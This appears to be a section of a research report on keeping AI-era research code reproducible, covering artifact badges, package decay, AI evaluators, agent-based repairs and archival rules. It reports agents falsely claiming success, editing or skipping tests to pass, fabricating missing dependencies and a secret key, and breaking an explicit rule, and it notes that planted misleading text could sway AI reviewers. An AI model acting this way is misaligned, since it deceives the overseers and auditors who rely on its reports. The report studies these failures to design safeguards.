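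Between 2021 and 2025, EuroSys awarded 161 Available badges, 136 Functional badges and 75 Results Reproduced badges. Many authors never applied for the Results Reproduced badge, so results without one are not necessarily wrong. Some experiments took too long or needed hardware that the evaluators didn't have. cTuning (2023) warns reviewers at another conference that repeating the training of a deep learning model can take weeks or months.

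The authors choose which of the paper's claims to list as supported by the package, and evaluators usually test only some of the experiments. D'Elia and colleagues recall evaluators asking why parts of a paper that seemed important were not on the list. They suggest that the paper's reviewers name the claims they expect the package to support. This seems even more important when the author is an AI agent, which could leave out a weak result without anyone noticing.

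A badge records that evaluators succeeded on one date, using the machines they had then and with the authors available to help. Later users have neither those machines nor the authors' help.

### Packages that had earned the highest badge

Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tested whether packages that had earned a Results Reproduced badge could be installed and run later. They took 97 such packages from two security conferences, some from 2020 and some from a recent year. They tried each package without contacting its authors and generally stopped after an hour.

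Twelve of the packages had disappeared or lacked essential parts, and another 23 needed hardware or software that most researchers don't have. Of the remaining 62, 43 ran within the hour, according to *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026), an article from the researchers' institute. Only 23 of those took less than ten minutes of active work. Three packages had stopped working just four months after their evaluation.

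The often-quoted figure that 44 percent of the packages were reusable therefore reflects other obstacles as well as decay, since a package that needs an unusual machine may have nothing wrong with it. Of the 62 packages that the researchers could fairly test, 69 percent ran. But the researchers did not check the papers' claims, so a package that ran and gave the wrong numbers would have counted as a success.

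Badged packages may also do better simply because careful authors apply for badges. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, compared two security conferences that evaluate artifacts with two that don't. They collected 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023, found packages for 579, and could run about 35 percent of these, usually allowing an hour for repairs. Of the two conferences with evaluation, WiSec had packages that were about as likely to run as those from the conferences without it, while ACSAC's evaluated packages ran more often. Over 90 percent of ACSAC's packages went through evaluation, so the difference is harder to attribute to a few careful volunteers. Evaluation alone is evidently not enough, and the comparison doesn't show what ACSAC did better.

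### A hundred packages from software engineering

In *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) give the most detailed account of why packages fail. They examined 1,372 papers from ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, and found 796 with a downloadable package that contained something to run. They drew a random sample of 100 of these, published between 2015 and 2024, some with badges and some without. Two of the researchers, both with more than ten years' experience in industry, spent about 650 hours trying to run the code.

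Forty packages ran completely, 24 ran in part and 36 did not run at all. Only 13 of the 40 ran without any changes. Fourteen of the 40 reproduced the results in the paper, 12 matched them only partly or not at all, and two produced no output. The other 12 produced output, but the researchers could not compare it with the paper because nothing explained how, so these packages are little more useful to a later checker than ones that don't run.

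Of the 40 that ran, 11 took less than two hours, 18 took between two and eight, and 11 took longer. The paper's abstract gives seven, not 11, for those under two hours. Small omissions could take hours to diagnose. One set of instructions left out an option that gives a container access to the GPU. The program then reported a division by zero, and the researchers needed five hours to find the cause.

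Of the 60 packages that failed fully or partly, 55 had environment problems. Most of these didn't specify the operating system or hardware, 33 didn't list all the software they needed, and 30 gave no version numbers. In 42 of the 60, the documentation had unclear or missing steps. Other packages lacked datasets or scripts, or contained files that no longer worked together because the authors had updated only some of them.

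When Muttakin and colleagues ran the packages in 2025, only 7 of the 22 from 2024 ran completely, compared with 8 of the 11 from 2021. The 2024 packages had had little time to decay, so age doesn't explain most of the failures. Many of the recent packages were probably incomplete when their authors published them. An archivist can catch such faults by testing a package before deposit, while the author still has the missing file or remembers the missing step.

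Packages with better documentation were much more likely to run. Muttakin and colleagues checked whether each package had a project overview, system requirements, installation instructions, the commands to run, and a way to check the results. About 86 percent of the packages with all five ran, but no package without any of them did. Authors who write good instructions probably also write tidier code, so adding instructions to a poor package would not help as much as these figures suggest.

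### Four years and ten years later

Lin and Zhang's study of search engines separates the effect of age from that of a new machine. Five of the seven systems worked on the older of their two servers, but only one, Terrier, worked on the newer server. Lin and Zhang got two more working there with some debugging, but counted these as failures because the scripts were supposed to work unaided. A package can therefore pass a test on the machine where it has always run and fail the same day on a newer one.

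Even Terrier's script was incomplete, because it never ran two of the Terrier ranking methods whose results the 2015 paper reported. Some of the other scripts finished without printing any scores, so Lin and Zhang had to search for the scores in differently named output files.

In its *Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge*, the journal ReScience invited scientists to rerun code behind papers they had published before 2010, with as few changes as possible, and to report what happened. The organisers expected most attempts to fail. According to BSSw, a website about scientific software, 38 scientists took part, and their difficulties included floppy disks and handwritten notes lost in a fire. But one participant reports in Slashdot's *Will Your Code Run Ten Years From Now?* (2020) that most of the scientists got their code to run.

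This success rate is weak evidence about old code in general. The participants volunteered, chose which paper to try, and ran code they had written themselves. One of them explains in *ten year reproducibility challenge* (2020) that he picked a paper partly because the analysis was compact and quick to run, and partly because he was proud of it. People who had lost their code had less reason to enter, since the organisers warned that reporting only the loss would not be very exciting. The challenge shows that code can still run after a decade when its author is there to revive it. An AI agent's code will rarely have such an author, because the session that wrote it is over and the model may no longer be available.

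### Code written by AI agents

AI-written code may not run on another machine even when it is new. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) gave the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini 100 programming tasks each. For every task, they asked the agent for a complete list of dependencies and for code that would be fully reproducible in a clean environment. They then tried to run each of the 300 projects on a freshly reset machine, installing only the dependencies the agent had declared.

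Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3 percent) ran. The share that ran was 89 percent for Python, 62 percent for JavaScript and 44 percent for Java. Missing dependencies caused only 10 of the 95 failures. Ordinary bugs, such as wrong file paths, caused 50, and in another 16 the code was too malformed to process.

Vangala and colleagues also report that the projects needed 13.5 times as many libraries as the agents had declared. Most of the extra libraries are ones that an installer fetches automatically, so the high ratio does not show that the agents were careless. One machine learning project declared three libraries and loaded 52, mainly because those three depend on many others. In 87 percent of projects, the agent had declared every library that its code used directly. The figure of 13.5 is also doubtful, because it is the average of 12.3 for Python, 9.7 for JavaScript and 18.4 for Java, while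 a chart in the same paper gives 2.5, 1.0 and 9.5 for those languages.

Libraries that the code uses only indirectly still matter to an archivist, because in a few years an installer may install different versions of them. Vilhuber (2024), in *Reproducibility in an AI World*, recommends listing only the libraries that the code uses directly, because a full list may include some that work on only one operating system. A package can contain both lists, the short one to help someone install the software on a different machine and the full one to record exactly which library versions produced the result.

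The agents in this study are now more than a year old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. A research agent also usually runs its code before reporting a result, so it should leave fewer plain bugs. But during a long run it may install libraries, download files and save intermediate results, and its final scripts may depend on them. Human authors have the same problem. Muttakin and colleagues found a list of more than 100 libraries that seemed to include every library on the author's computer, even some that existed only there.

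### A test at deposit

These failures suggest testing each package on a clean machine with the network switched off, by someone who did not write the code. The checker compares the results with the saved outputs, and someone repeats the test after a year. Suppose the package for the random forest of 2018 includes the original container image, built under the name `forest`. The central part of the test then takes four commands:

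```bash
sha256sum -c hashes.txt
docker load -i forest-image.tar
docker run --network none forest > rerun.txt
diff rerun.txt saved-score.txt
```

The first command checks every listed file against its hash. The second loads the image, and the third runs the script without a network connection and saves the score. The last compares this score with the original and prints nothing if they match. If the checker had rebuilt the image from the Dockerfile, the script would have trained a hundred trees instead of ten, and `diff` would probably have printed two different scores.

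The checker should test a copy downloaded from the archive before the deposit becomes final. EuroSys authors often upload the permanent version only after the evaluation, and D'Elia and colleagues saw several accidentally remove important scripts or data while tidying up.

**A clean machine** exposes software and files that the author forgot to include. Vilhuber, who checks packages for the American Economic Association's journals, says that rerunning code on the author's own computer proves little. That computer already has the right libraries and folders, as well as intermediate files that may be missing from the package. The checker's computer can hide faults too. When four outsiders repeated some of Muttakin and colleagues' tests, the only disagreement was about a package that needed programming tools it did not install, which one of the outsiders already had. Public research machines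 help to avoid this problem, and IEEE S&P's *Evaluation* describes how a security conference used them for its tests wherever possible.

**Switching off the network** shows what the package still has to download. Six of Lin and Zhang's seven scripts began by downloading the search engine itself. Only one of those downloads had disappeared after four years, but this test would have revealed all six on the first day. If the package is supposed to contain all the sources, the checker should also rebuild the environment offline. The random forest's Dockerfile would fail that rebuild because it downloads NumPy and scikit-learn.

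Calls to a hosted AI model fail without a network as well. Vilhuber describes trying a package from 2023 that sent questions to GPT-4. The script stopped at a prompt for an access key, and the current version of OpenAI's library no longer supported the script's commands. With an older version, the service rejected the request because the account had no credit. When the script ran, GPT-4 gave a different list of answers. To pass an offline test, such a package must contain the original replies and a script that can read them, as Fujimura required of the agents in that study.

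**A checker who did not write the code** exposes missing instructions. The checker should not ask the author for help, since any explanation that isn't in the package will be lost. If the checker has a question, the author should add the answer to the package, and a new checker should repeat the test. One script that runs all the others in the right order prevents many of these questions, but Vilhuber reports that only 31 percent of 8,280 packages from leading economics journals had one. If the author is an AI agent, a new session of the same model can do this part of the test, provided it cannot see the old session's memory or trajectory. A model from another family would be better, because it is less likely to make the same assumptions.

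**A comparison with saved outputs** exposes silent failures and numbers in the paper that the code never produced. It needs a file that links each table and figure to an output, and a tolerance set in advance for results that vary. The checker should move the saved outputs off the test machine before the run, or a script that fails to compute anything might leave an old result in place. Code can also pass by printing a number that someone typed into it. To detect this, the checker can change an input, for example by removing half the training data, and see whether the result changes.

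When a full run would take weeks, the checker can recompute the tables from the saved outputs and run a small version of the experiment. Log files from the original run are then the only evidence that the full run finished. They are weaker evidence than a rerun, especially if the agent could edit them.

**Repeating the test after a year** exposes decay that a test on the day of deposit cannot. The repeat should ideally use two machines, one as similar as possible to the original and one that is new. If the package fails only on the new one, the change of machine is responsible, and the older environment can still serve as a reference for repairs. Some decay is predictable, and running the package in a virtual machine with its clock set five years ahead will reveal certificates that will expire by then.

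An archive with thousands of packages can repeat the test on a random sample. If 3 percent of all packages had stopped working, the chance that 100 random packages would all pass is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If all 100 pass, that is therefore fairly good evidence that fewer than 3 percent of the archive's packages have failed. Packages that support a current safety assessment are too important to sample, so every one of them should be retested.

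### Whether an AI can do the evaluating

Muttakin and colleagues spent about six and a half hours on each package, so institutions that produce research in bulk will want AI evaluators.

In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an agent to evaluate research packages and tested it on 60 from software engineering conferences. The agent reads the documentation, sets up the environment, runs a representative part of the experiments and looks for a link between the output and the paper's claims. It then recommends either no badge or an Available, Functional or Reusable badge. Its recommendation matched the human verdict 70.6 percent of the time, averaged over three runs.

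People don't always agree on badges either. Two of the researchers applied an early version of the scoring rules to 24 other packages and chose the same badge for only 54 percent. They disagreed, for example, about whether a functional package had to reproduce everything or only a representative part. Clearer rules helped both people and machines. Three general-purpose coding agents matched the human verdicts on 34 to 49 percent of packages when they had only ACM's official policy, and on 53 to 56 percent with the new rules.

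The kind of mistake the AI evaluator makes matters more than its overall score. People judged 34 of the 60 packages to be at least functional. On average, the evaluator passed 24 of these and wrongly passed fewer than one of the others. If people had accepted its passes and tested only the packages it rejected, they would have had about 36 to test instead of 60. The evaluator was much weaker at judging whether others could reuse the code, and recognised only about half of the reusable packages. It was also inconsistent, giving the same badge in all three runs for only 32 of the 60 packages. But at about 13 cents a run, three runs for each of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study would cost around $600. Wu and colleagues used an inexpensive model, so a stronger one might do better.

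The agent in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) had less success with installation, setting up only 28 percent of the security packages that human experts had run. When it fails, it leaves the unfinished container and an error log so that a person can continue. Heye and colleagues intend it to support human reviewers, not replace them.

An AI evaluator can also make a bad package look good by fixing it. Agents are good at repairing failing code, but the test is meant to show whether the package works as deposited. Wu and colleagues' agent must log every change on a five-level scale. Running the code exactly as documented is level 0, correcting a path is level 2, and changing the algorithm, the model or the way the code generates results is level 4, which rules out a Functional badge. The agent logs each change before it knows whether the code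 will run, so it cannot understate the change afterwards. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes AI reviews of 117 AI-written papers in which the reviewing agents could read the files but not alter them. A deposit test needs to keep the original files locked and log any repairs, which the agent should make in a separate copy.

These evaluators have mostly judged packages by human researchers who had no reason to deceive them. Heye and colleagues mention that AI tools for peer review are still vulnerable to deliberately misleading inputs, and an agent could put such text in its documentation to get its work accepted. Ordinary programs should therefore do as much of the test as possible. A program can reset the machine, cut the network, check the hashes and compare the numbers, and misleading text in the package cannot make it ignore a mismatch.

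An AI evaluator can install the package and write up the evidence. People should still choose which claims to test, examine the rejections and repeat a random sample of the passes. They also need to form their own view before reading the AI's report. In a small trial by Wu and colleagues, reviewers who had the report agreed with it in 15 of 16 cases, which could mean that the report was right or that the reviewers trusted it too readily.

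## Getting a decayed package to run again

A package that passed its test at deposit may stop working a few years later, but a coding agent can sometimes repair it for less than a dollar. If repair is that cheap, strict archiving may be a waste of money. An institution could keep the paper, the code and the data, and leave the rest to whatever agents exist when somebody wants to check the result.

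An agent can get a decayed package running again by rebuilding the old environment around unchanged code, changing the code to suit a modern environment, or reimplementing the method from the paper. The more code the agent has to write, the weaker a match with the paper's reported numbers is as evidence about the original code.

### Rebuilding the old environment

In *RELAY*, the largest study of old environments, Nourry and Higo (2026) tried to rebuild 14,159 old versions of open-source programs and make them crash again. The versions came from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which feeds unusual inputs to programs and, when one crashes, records its version, the build instructions and the input. The researchers had the right source code in every case, but 9,868 attempts (69.7 percent) failed. Some of the failures were temporary, since 286 of the 2,451 cases they later tried to repair built on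 another attempt without any repair.

Nourry and Higo allowed changes only to the environment, such as the Dockerfile, the build script and download addresses. Their software rejected any edit to the program's source code or recorded input. Many builds had failed for the same reason, so they had an AI model write repair rules that could apply to more than one build. One rule, which redirects downloads from an archive that is no longer available, helped restore 67 builds. Altogether, 52 rules helped restore 469 builds.

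They also tested agents that worked on one case at a time. On 50 failing cases, the rules restored 30 and the agents 24 or 26, depending on the model. Trying the rules first and then an agent on the remaining cases would have restored 37 to 39. The comparison favours the rules, because rules had already restored all 50 cases once. On another 57 cases, which the rules had left unresolved, the agents restored only 10 to 16. With the one hosted model in these comparisons, each restored build cost about 44 cents in the first set and $1.45 in the second.

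A package that builds again may not behave as it did before. Only 52.7 percent of the builds that the rules repaired still crashed on the recorded input. The repairs probably did not cause this, since the rate was 50.7 percent for builds that had needed no repair. Without the recorded inputs, Nourry and Higo would have counted all of these builds as restored, including the roughly half that no longer reproduced the crash under study.

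Agents have also had trouble with research code. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 51 tasks based on papers from 2008 to 2025. For each one, the agent received the paper, its code and a bare virtual machine, and a hidden test then ran a short version of one of the paper's experiments. The five models succeeded on 7.8 to 51.0 percent of the tasks, and on 0 to 40 percent of the ten that used code from 2011 to 2018. The researchers had got all 51 working themselves, so every task was possible.

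The most common failure was stopping too early. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent ended the work itself, and in 60 of those it reported success. One agent had to set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks. It tried the method's own library on a toy model, saw no error and reported that the setup was complete. The paper's experiment then failed because another library was missing.

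Age explains only part of the difficulty. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 44 AI repositories, all dating from 2024 or later, and did not let them alter the existing source files. The agents got the deep learning software to recognise the GPU in 80 to 93 percent of the repositories, but the repository's own program ran on a single GPU in only 42 to 49 percent, and on several GPUs in 34 to 38 percent. Three of the agents each claimed 14 to 20 capabilities that failed when tested. The fourth made only four such claims, mainly because it left a field blank when it was unsure.

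Newer models would probably do better on both benchmarks, but they could still stop too early if they only have to pass a test they wrote themselves.

### Changing the code

When nobody can rebuild the old environment, for instance because the GPUs it needs no longer exist, someone has to change the code. In *RepoRescue*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 193 Python and 122 Java repositories that passed their own tests in a reconstructed old environment but failed them in a modern one. They told agents to repair the source code without changing the tests.

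Five agents got the tests to pass in 36.8 to 51.8 percent of the Python repositories. Lin and colleagues then undid every edit to a test file, since such edits were forbidden, and ran the tests again. GPT-5.2, working in OpenAI's Codex software, kept nearly all its successes and ended at 49.7 percent. The other four agents, which used various models in Anthropic's Claude Code software, fell to between 19.7 and 24.4 percent. Between 38 and 53 percent of their apparent successes had depended on those edits.

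About 90 percent of these edits were plausible updates, such as replacing an abandoned testing library. The rest were bypasses, such as marking a failing test to be skipped. An auditor has to review both kinds, because the tests are often the best description of what the old code was supposed to do.

Blocking edits to the test files worked better than forbidding them. An agent using the model Kimi K2.5 repaired 41.5 percent of the repositories when the test files were locked, compared with 22.8 percent when the researchers removed its test edits afterwards. The agent was therefore capable of many repairs that it didn't make when it could edit the tests. In Java, undoing the test edits lowered the success rates of three agents from 54–84 percent to 48–71 percent. The Java rates are higher partly because the researchers had already updated the old build settings.

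Passing the tests is also weak evidence that the software works. Lin and colleagues examined 34 abandoned Python projects that passed their tests after a repair. Only 22 worked in realistic use, and only 12 of those had a repair that addressed the original failure without introducing a fault the researchers could find. One kind of new fault was an exception handler so broad that it hid errors. In a data analysis, such a handler could silently drop every row that the new library fails to read.

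A successful repair may change the property a paper studies. SILT, one of the older systems in DeployBench, is a 2011 program for storing and looking up data quickly with little memory. To make it compile, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line compatibility layer and changed eight other files. SILT then passed the hidden test. But the new layer replaces a library that coordinates parallel work, so it could affect the program's speed. If the speed in a rerun differed from the paper's, a checker would have to find out whether the repair caused the difference.

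In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) used a stricter measure of success, counting a repair only if the results matched the stored originals. They planted faults ranging from wrong file paths to missing functions in 130 copies of five studies with working code in the statistical language R. Models that could only read a prompt and return a corrected script succeeded in 31 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model, the fault and the prompt. Agents that could open files and rerun the code succeeded in 69 to 96 percent.

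These rates are probably too optimistic for real decay, because the researchers supplied a suitable version of R and planted only faults they had thought of. When they removed part of the analysis, the agent also had to write a replacement, so a match in those cases partly reflects how well the agent read the paper.

Agents can also modernise research software that people still use. OpenAI's *Scientific Computing in the Age of Agentic AI*, released in July 2026, describes eight such projects. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, the agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether the science was right. While rewriting the statistics library bayesm, an agent inverted a control parameter and separately made a calculation error. The output looked plausible, and the researchers found the calculation error only by running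 the code on thousands of synthetic datasets with known answers.

Another team rewrote STAR, a program that works out where fragments of genetic code belong in a genome. The new program agreed with the old one on more than 99.8 percent of 10,000 yeast fragments. That is good enough for many purposes, but someone checking a particular finding would need to know whether it depends on the fragments on which the two programs disagree. OpenAI notes that mature scientific software contains undocumented conventions that a translation of the source code cannot reproduce. OpenAI's eight projects are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often rewrites make such mistakes.

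### Reimplementing from the paper

If the code is lost or beyond repair, an agent can write new code from the paper. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 social science papers whose results others had already reproduced with the original code. Each agent received the data, a description of the methods and the paper's tables with the numbers removed, but not the paper itself. In earlier trials, agents that could see the results had often copied them.

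The agents produced about four-fifths of the regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one variable is associated with another. Between 78 and 91 percent of these had the same sign as in the paper. Guessing that every coefficient was positive would have been right for 68 percent. More than 80 percent of the best agent's coefficients also fell within the original 95 percent confidence interval.

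The largest source of mismatches was papers that left out or misdescribed something the code did. One paper did not explain how its data recorded political parties, so one agent wrongly assumed that 100 meant the Democrats, while another correctly guessed 200. The problem could be worse for papers written by AI systems, since some have failed to mention that the system replaced its dataset.

A single reimplementation is also a noisy test. When Kohler and colleagues had two agents repeat 20 papers, the overall quality of the tables stayed fairly stable, but about half of the coefficients showed statistically significant differences between runs of the same agent. Agents can therefore often recover the direction of a finding without the original code, but are much less reliable at confirming the exact figure. Kohler and colleagues suggest treating the code as the authoritative record of what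 researchers did and the paper as the explanation of why.

### Repairs that invent what is missing

Sometimes a repair is impossible because a dependency no longer exists or the agent has no permission to download it. The agent should then stop and report this. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested whether agents do so, using small repositories built to need a package the agents could not legitimately get. The repositories' tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute for the package or altered the tests.

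Two existing systems for setting up repositories, Repo2Run and SetupX, each did this in 15 of 16 runs and recorded a success in most of those runs. SetupX behaved well when an honest solution existed. Matter removed a component from each of three real projects, and the agent found the genuine component in a public source every time. In a fourth project, the tests needed an unavailable secret key, and the agent made one up and changed the test's expected answer to match it.

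Telling the agent not to write substitutes helped only a little. With this rule in SetupX's prompt, the agent still wrote substitutes in 15 of 24 runs. In one run, it recalled the rule, then described the fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

Matter then wrote a simpler agent to find out what would prevent this. A tool for reporting problems made no difference on its own, because neither of the two models tested ever used it. With an explicit rule and a reporting tool that ended the run, neither model produced a substitute in any of its 16 runs. The same combination worked in SetupX once the model could call the reporting tool directly. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still passed the tests until Matter also replaced the prompt and removed a reminder that told the model after every step to get the tests to pass. These results come from only two impossible repositories,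 but they suggest that pressure to pass a test can lead a model to break a clear rule.

Replacing a missing dependency with a substitute is more dangerous for an auditor than a crash, because the evaluator still runs and prints a score. If nobody can download the hallucination detector that graded one of Chen and colleagues' benchmarks by 2031, an agent might write a short program with the same name that grades answers by some crude rule. If the package lists a hash for every dependency, the substitute's hash will not match the listed one. Saved answers and verdicts provide another check, because the substitute would probably grade many of the old answers differently.

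### A repair that others can check

The following procedure makes it possible for someone else to judge a repair:

1. **Protect the original.** Lock it, as in the deposit test, and let the repairer work on a copy. The agents that Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PaperRepro*, built for checking social science papers edit only copies of scripts.
2. **Fix the comparison before the repair.** List the saved outputs that the repaired code has to match and a tolerance for each, and timestamp the list. Keep the outputs where the repairer cannot read them.
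3. **Run the unchanged package more than once.** A server may only have been down for the day.
4. **Start with the least intrusive repair.** Try the stored image, then a rebuilt environment, and change the code only if both fail.
5. **Lock the tests, the data and the scoring code.** If one of them needs a repair, a person should approve it separately.
6. **Provide a way to give up.** The repairer needs a tool for reporting that something is missing, and its instructions should treat such a report as an acceptable result.
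7. **Record each change separately,** with the error that prompted it and the reason for the solution.
8. **Have an ordinary program compare the outputs.** The repairer should not grade its own work. Philip Ewels, who led one of the projects in OpenAI's report, never let the models judge their own accuracy and built a separate set of tests.
9. **Undo the changes one at a time,** and drop any that turn out to be unnecessary. When Nourry and Higo reran 49 restored builds without their repairs, 25 of them still worked.

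The repairer should also be unrelated to the system that did the research, since a related model might repeat the original mistake when it replaces a lost line of code. Using two model families is practical. In another of OpenAI's eight projects, Claude Code and Codex took turns as developer and reviewer. A second system may also succeed where the first fails. The five agents in *RepoRescue* together got the tests to pass in 62.7 percent of the Python repositories, compared with 51.8 percent for the best agent alone.

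### A score that moved

The 2018 random forest script shows how saved intermediate results can explain a changed number. Suppose its data had 1,000 rows, so it scored the forest on 200, and that it printed an accuracy of 0.865 (173 correct answers). In 2031 an agent replaces `np.float` with `float`, and the script runs again but prints 0.900 (180 correct).

With only these two scores, an auditor might not even look for a cause, because two independent scores on 200 cases can easily differ by 3.5 points. But suppose that the author had added these lines to the end of the script:

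```python
import hashlib

print("features", hashlib.sha256(X.tobytes()).hexdigest())
print("labels", hashlib.sha256(y.tobytes()).hexdigest())
print("trees", len(model.estimators_))
np.savetxt("probabilities.txt", model.predict_proba(X[800:])[:, 1])
```

They record a hash of the data as loaded, the number of trees, and the forest's probability for each of the 200 cases. The auditor can now compare the two runs step by step.

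| Step | Saved in 2018 | Repaired script |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as loaded | Hash begins 7c1e | Hash begins 7c1e |
| Labels, as loaded | Hash begins 04ab | Hash begins 04ab |
| Trees in the forest | 10 | 100 |
| Probability for the first test case | 0.7 | 0.73 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.865 | 0.900 |

The features match, so neither the data file nor the agent's repair caused the change. If the agent had written `np.float32`, which stores fewer digits, the feature hash would have differed. The runs first differ in the number of trees. Even if nobody had recorded that number, the saved probabilities would have suggested it, because they are all multiples of 0.1.

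Once two runs differ at one step, they usually differ at every later step. To test a later step on its own, the auditor can run it on the saved output of the previous step. Here, the auditor scores the 2018 probabilities with the modern software and gets 0.865. The scoring step therefore still works, so the change must come from the forest.

The documentation for the old library confirms that it used ten trees by default. The auditor sets the number to ten in the repaired copy, records the reason and reruns it. If all 200 probabilities now match, the changed default explains the whole difference, and the auditor has reproduced the original result. If some still differ, the library must have changed in another way too. The auditor can look for that change by starting from the original image and updating one library at a time.

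Matching 200 probabilities is much stronger evidence that a repair is correct than matching one score. Suppose a repairer doesn't know the cause and tries different settings until the script prints 0.865. With 200 cases, only 13 scores are possible between 0.84 and 0.90. If a wrong setting is equally likely to give any of them, the chance that at least one of 20 wrong settings gives the right score is 1 − (12/13)²⁰, or about 80 percent. The repairer therefore needs a reason for each change other than the result it produces, such as an entry in the release notes.

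### What must have been kept

Whether a successful repair verifies anything depends on what the repairer and the auditor had to work with.

| Repair | What someone must have kept | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Old environment, unchanged code | Code, data, exact software versions, the dependencies themselves and saved outputs | The original code gives the published result |
| Changed code | Original code, data, saved outputs and intermediate results, and the record of changes | The changed code gives the same result on this data; the record shows how much of the original remains |
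| Reimplementation | Data, a full description of the method and saved outputs | The result does not depend on a peculiarity of the original code |

If the code calls a hosted model, the package also needs the saved replies.

If decayed packages are easy to repair, there is less reason to keep every one ready to run. For a minor result, it may be enough to store the files and let a future agent rebuild the environment if anybody asks. This avoids maintaining and retesting thousands of packages that nobody may ever open. But the institution in the opening proposal kept only the paper, the code and the data, so it would have no saved outputs or intermediate results. It could compare a new run only with the figures in the paper, and the source of any difference would be hard to trace.

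The dependencies are also worth keeping, where their licences allow, because an agent that has the real dependency doesn't need to invent one. Nourry and Higo recommend that maintainers of old software collections archive installers and source packages, along with logs, earlier repairs and the results of running each recorded input.

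## Setting an archival standard

A laboratory that wants its research to stay checkable needs a written rule on what to keep, how long to keep it, who is responsible for it, and whether it must still run. No standard or law in force in late 2026 covers all four points for AI research. Archivists have written good rules about custody, software researchers have asked for code that runs, and regulators have set retention periods, so a laboratory has to draw on all three.

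### What existing rules require

| Rule | What someone must keep | How long | Who is responsible | Must it still run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR principles for research software | Software with an identifier, licence, description and history | No term, but the description should outlast the software | The software's owner | Yes, as an aspiration |
| OAIS archive model (ISO 14721) | Whatever the archive accepts, with the information needed to understand it | Long term, possibly for ever | The archive | Only if the archive makes this an objective |
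| Software Heritage identifier (ISO/IEC 18670) | Nothing; it defines how to compute an identifier | No term | Nobody | No |
| Good laboratory practice | Study plan, raw data, samples, final report, and records of staff, equipment and procedures | National authorities decide | The test facility | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Ten years after the system reaches the market; at least six months for logs | The provider; also the deployer for logs | No |
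| EU AI Act and code of practice, general-purpose models | Documentation of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | Ten years after the model reaches the market, under the code | The provider | No |

FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *Introducing the FAIR Principles for research software* (Barker, Chue Hong and colleagues, 2022) says that reusable software must also be usable, meaning that a computer can execute it. This is the only general requirement in the table that code must run, but the paper calls the principles aspirational and sets no test or time limit. Its definition of research software also excludes operating systems and libraries not made for research, which the owner must refer to but need not keep. The 2018 random forest script could have followed every principle and still have stopped at `np.float` a few years later.

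The Open Archival Information System (OAIS) is a model that space agencies developed for any organisation that preserves information for a defined group of future users. CCSDS's *Recommended Practice for an OAIS Reference Model* (2012) requires an archive to obtain enough control over its material to preserve it, plan for its own closure, and never delete anything ad hoc. The archive must also ensure that users can understand the material without help from the experts who produced it. If an AI archive defines its users as competent auditors who have never worked at the laboratory, this last requirement is close to what a deposit test by a stranger measures.

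The current edition of ISO's *Reference model for an open archival information system (OAIS)* (2025) introduces preservation objectives so that archives can test more consistently whether material is understandable. It also mentions organisations that need to reprocess their information to reproduce results. A laboratory could therefore adopt "an outsider can rerun this within the stated tolerance" as an objective. But the standard prescribes no method, and an archive of well-described code that no longer runs could still conform.

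ISO's *Audit and Certification of Trustworthy Digital Repositories* (2025) contains the criteria for judging an archive, and its *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of candidate trustworthy digital repositories* (2025) sets rules for the auditors. A certificate is good evidence that the archive has sound finances and procedures, but it doesn't mean that anyone has run a particular package.

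The ISO/IEC standard *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID) Specification V1.2* (2025) defines how to compute Software Heritage identifiers but doesn't require anyone to keep the code. It is useful here because contracts and regulations can now identify the exact code they cover.

Good laboratory practice is the closest precedent for a company that tests the safety of its own products. American regulators introduced these rules for drug testing in the late 1970s, after inspectors found invented and missing data in safety studies. The OECD's version, last revised in 1997, requires an archive with an index, restricted entry, and a record of everything that goes in or out. The facility must also keep old versions of its procedures and the documents showing that its computer systems worked properly. The American rules define raw data as the records needed to reconstruct and evaluate a study's report.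 Inspectors must be able to retrace the study, but the rules don't require it to be repeatable.

American pesticide rules come close to counting the retention period from a result's last use. If a study supported a permit, its records must stay in the archive for as long as the company holds that permit.

The EU AI Act mainly requires documents. Under Article 18, providers of high-risk systems must keep records for ten years, and under Article 19 they must keep automatic logs for at least six months. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of these models must document how they trained and tested each model and what the evaluations found. Signatories of the voluntary code of practice also agree to keep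 earlier versions of this documentation for ten years and, for the most capable models, to keep a detailed description of the safety evaluations and their results.

The code also expects those evaluations to be reproducible, but its ten-year rule covers only their description. A provider could still have a full account of an honesty test in 2036, long after deleting the test's software, its outputs and the model. The Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, so it would not cover most of the experiments in a study like Chen and colleagues'.

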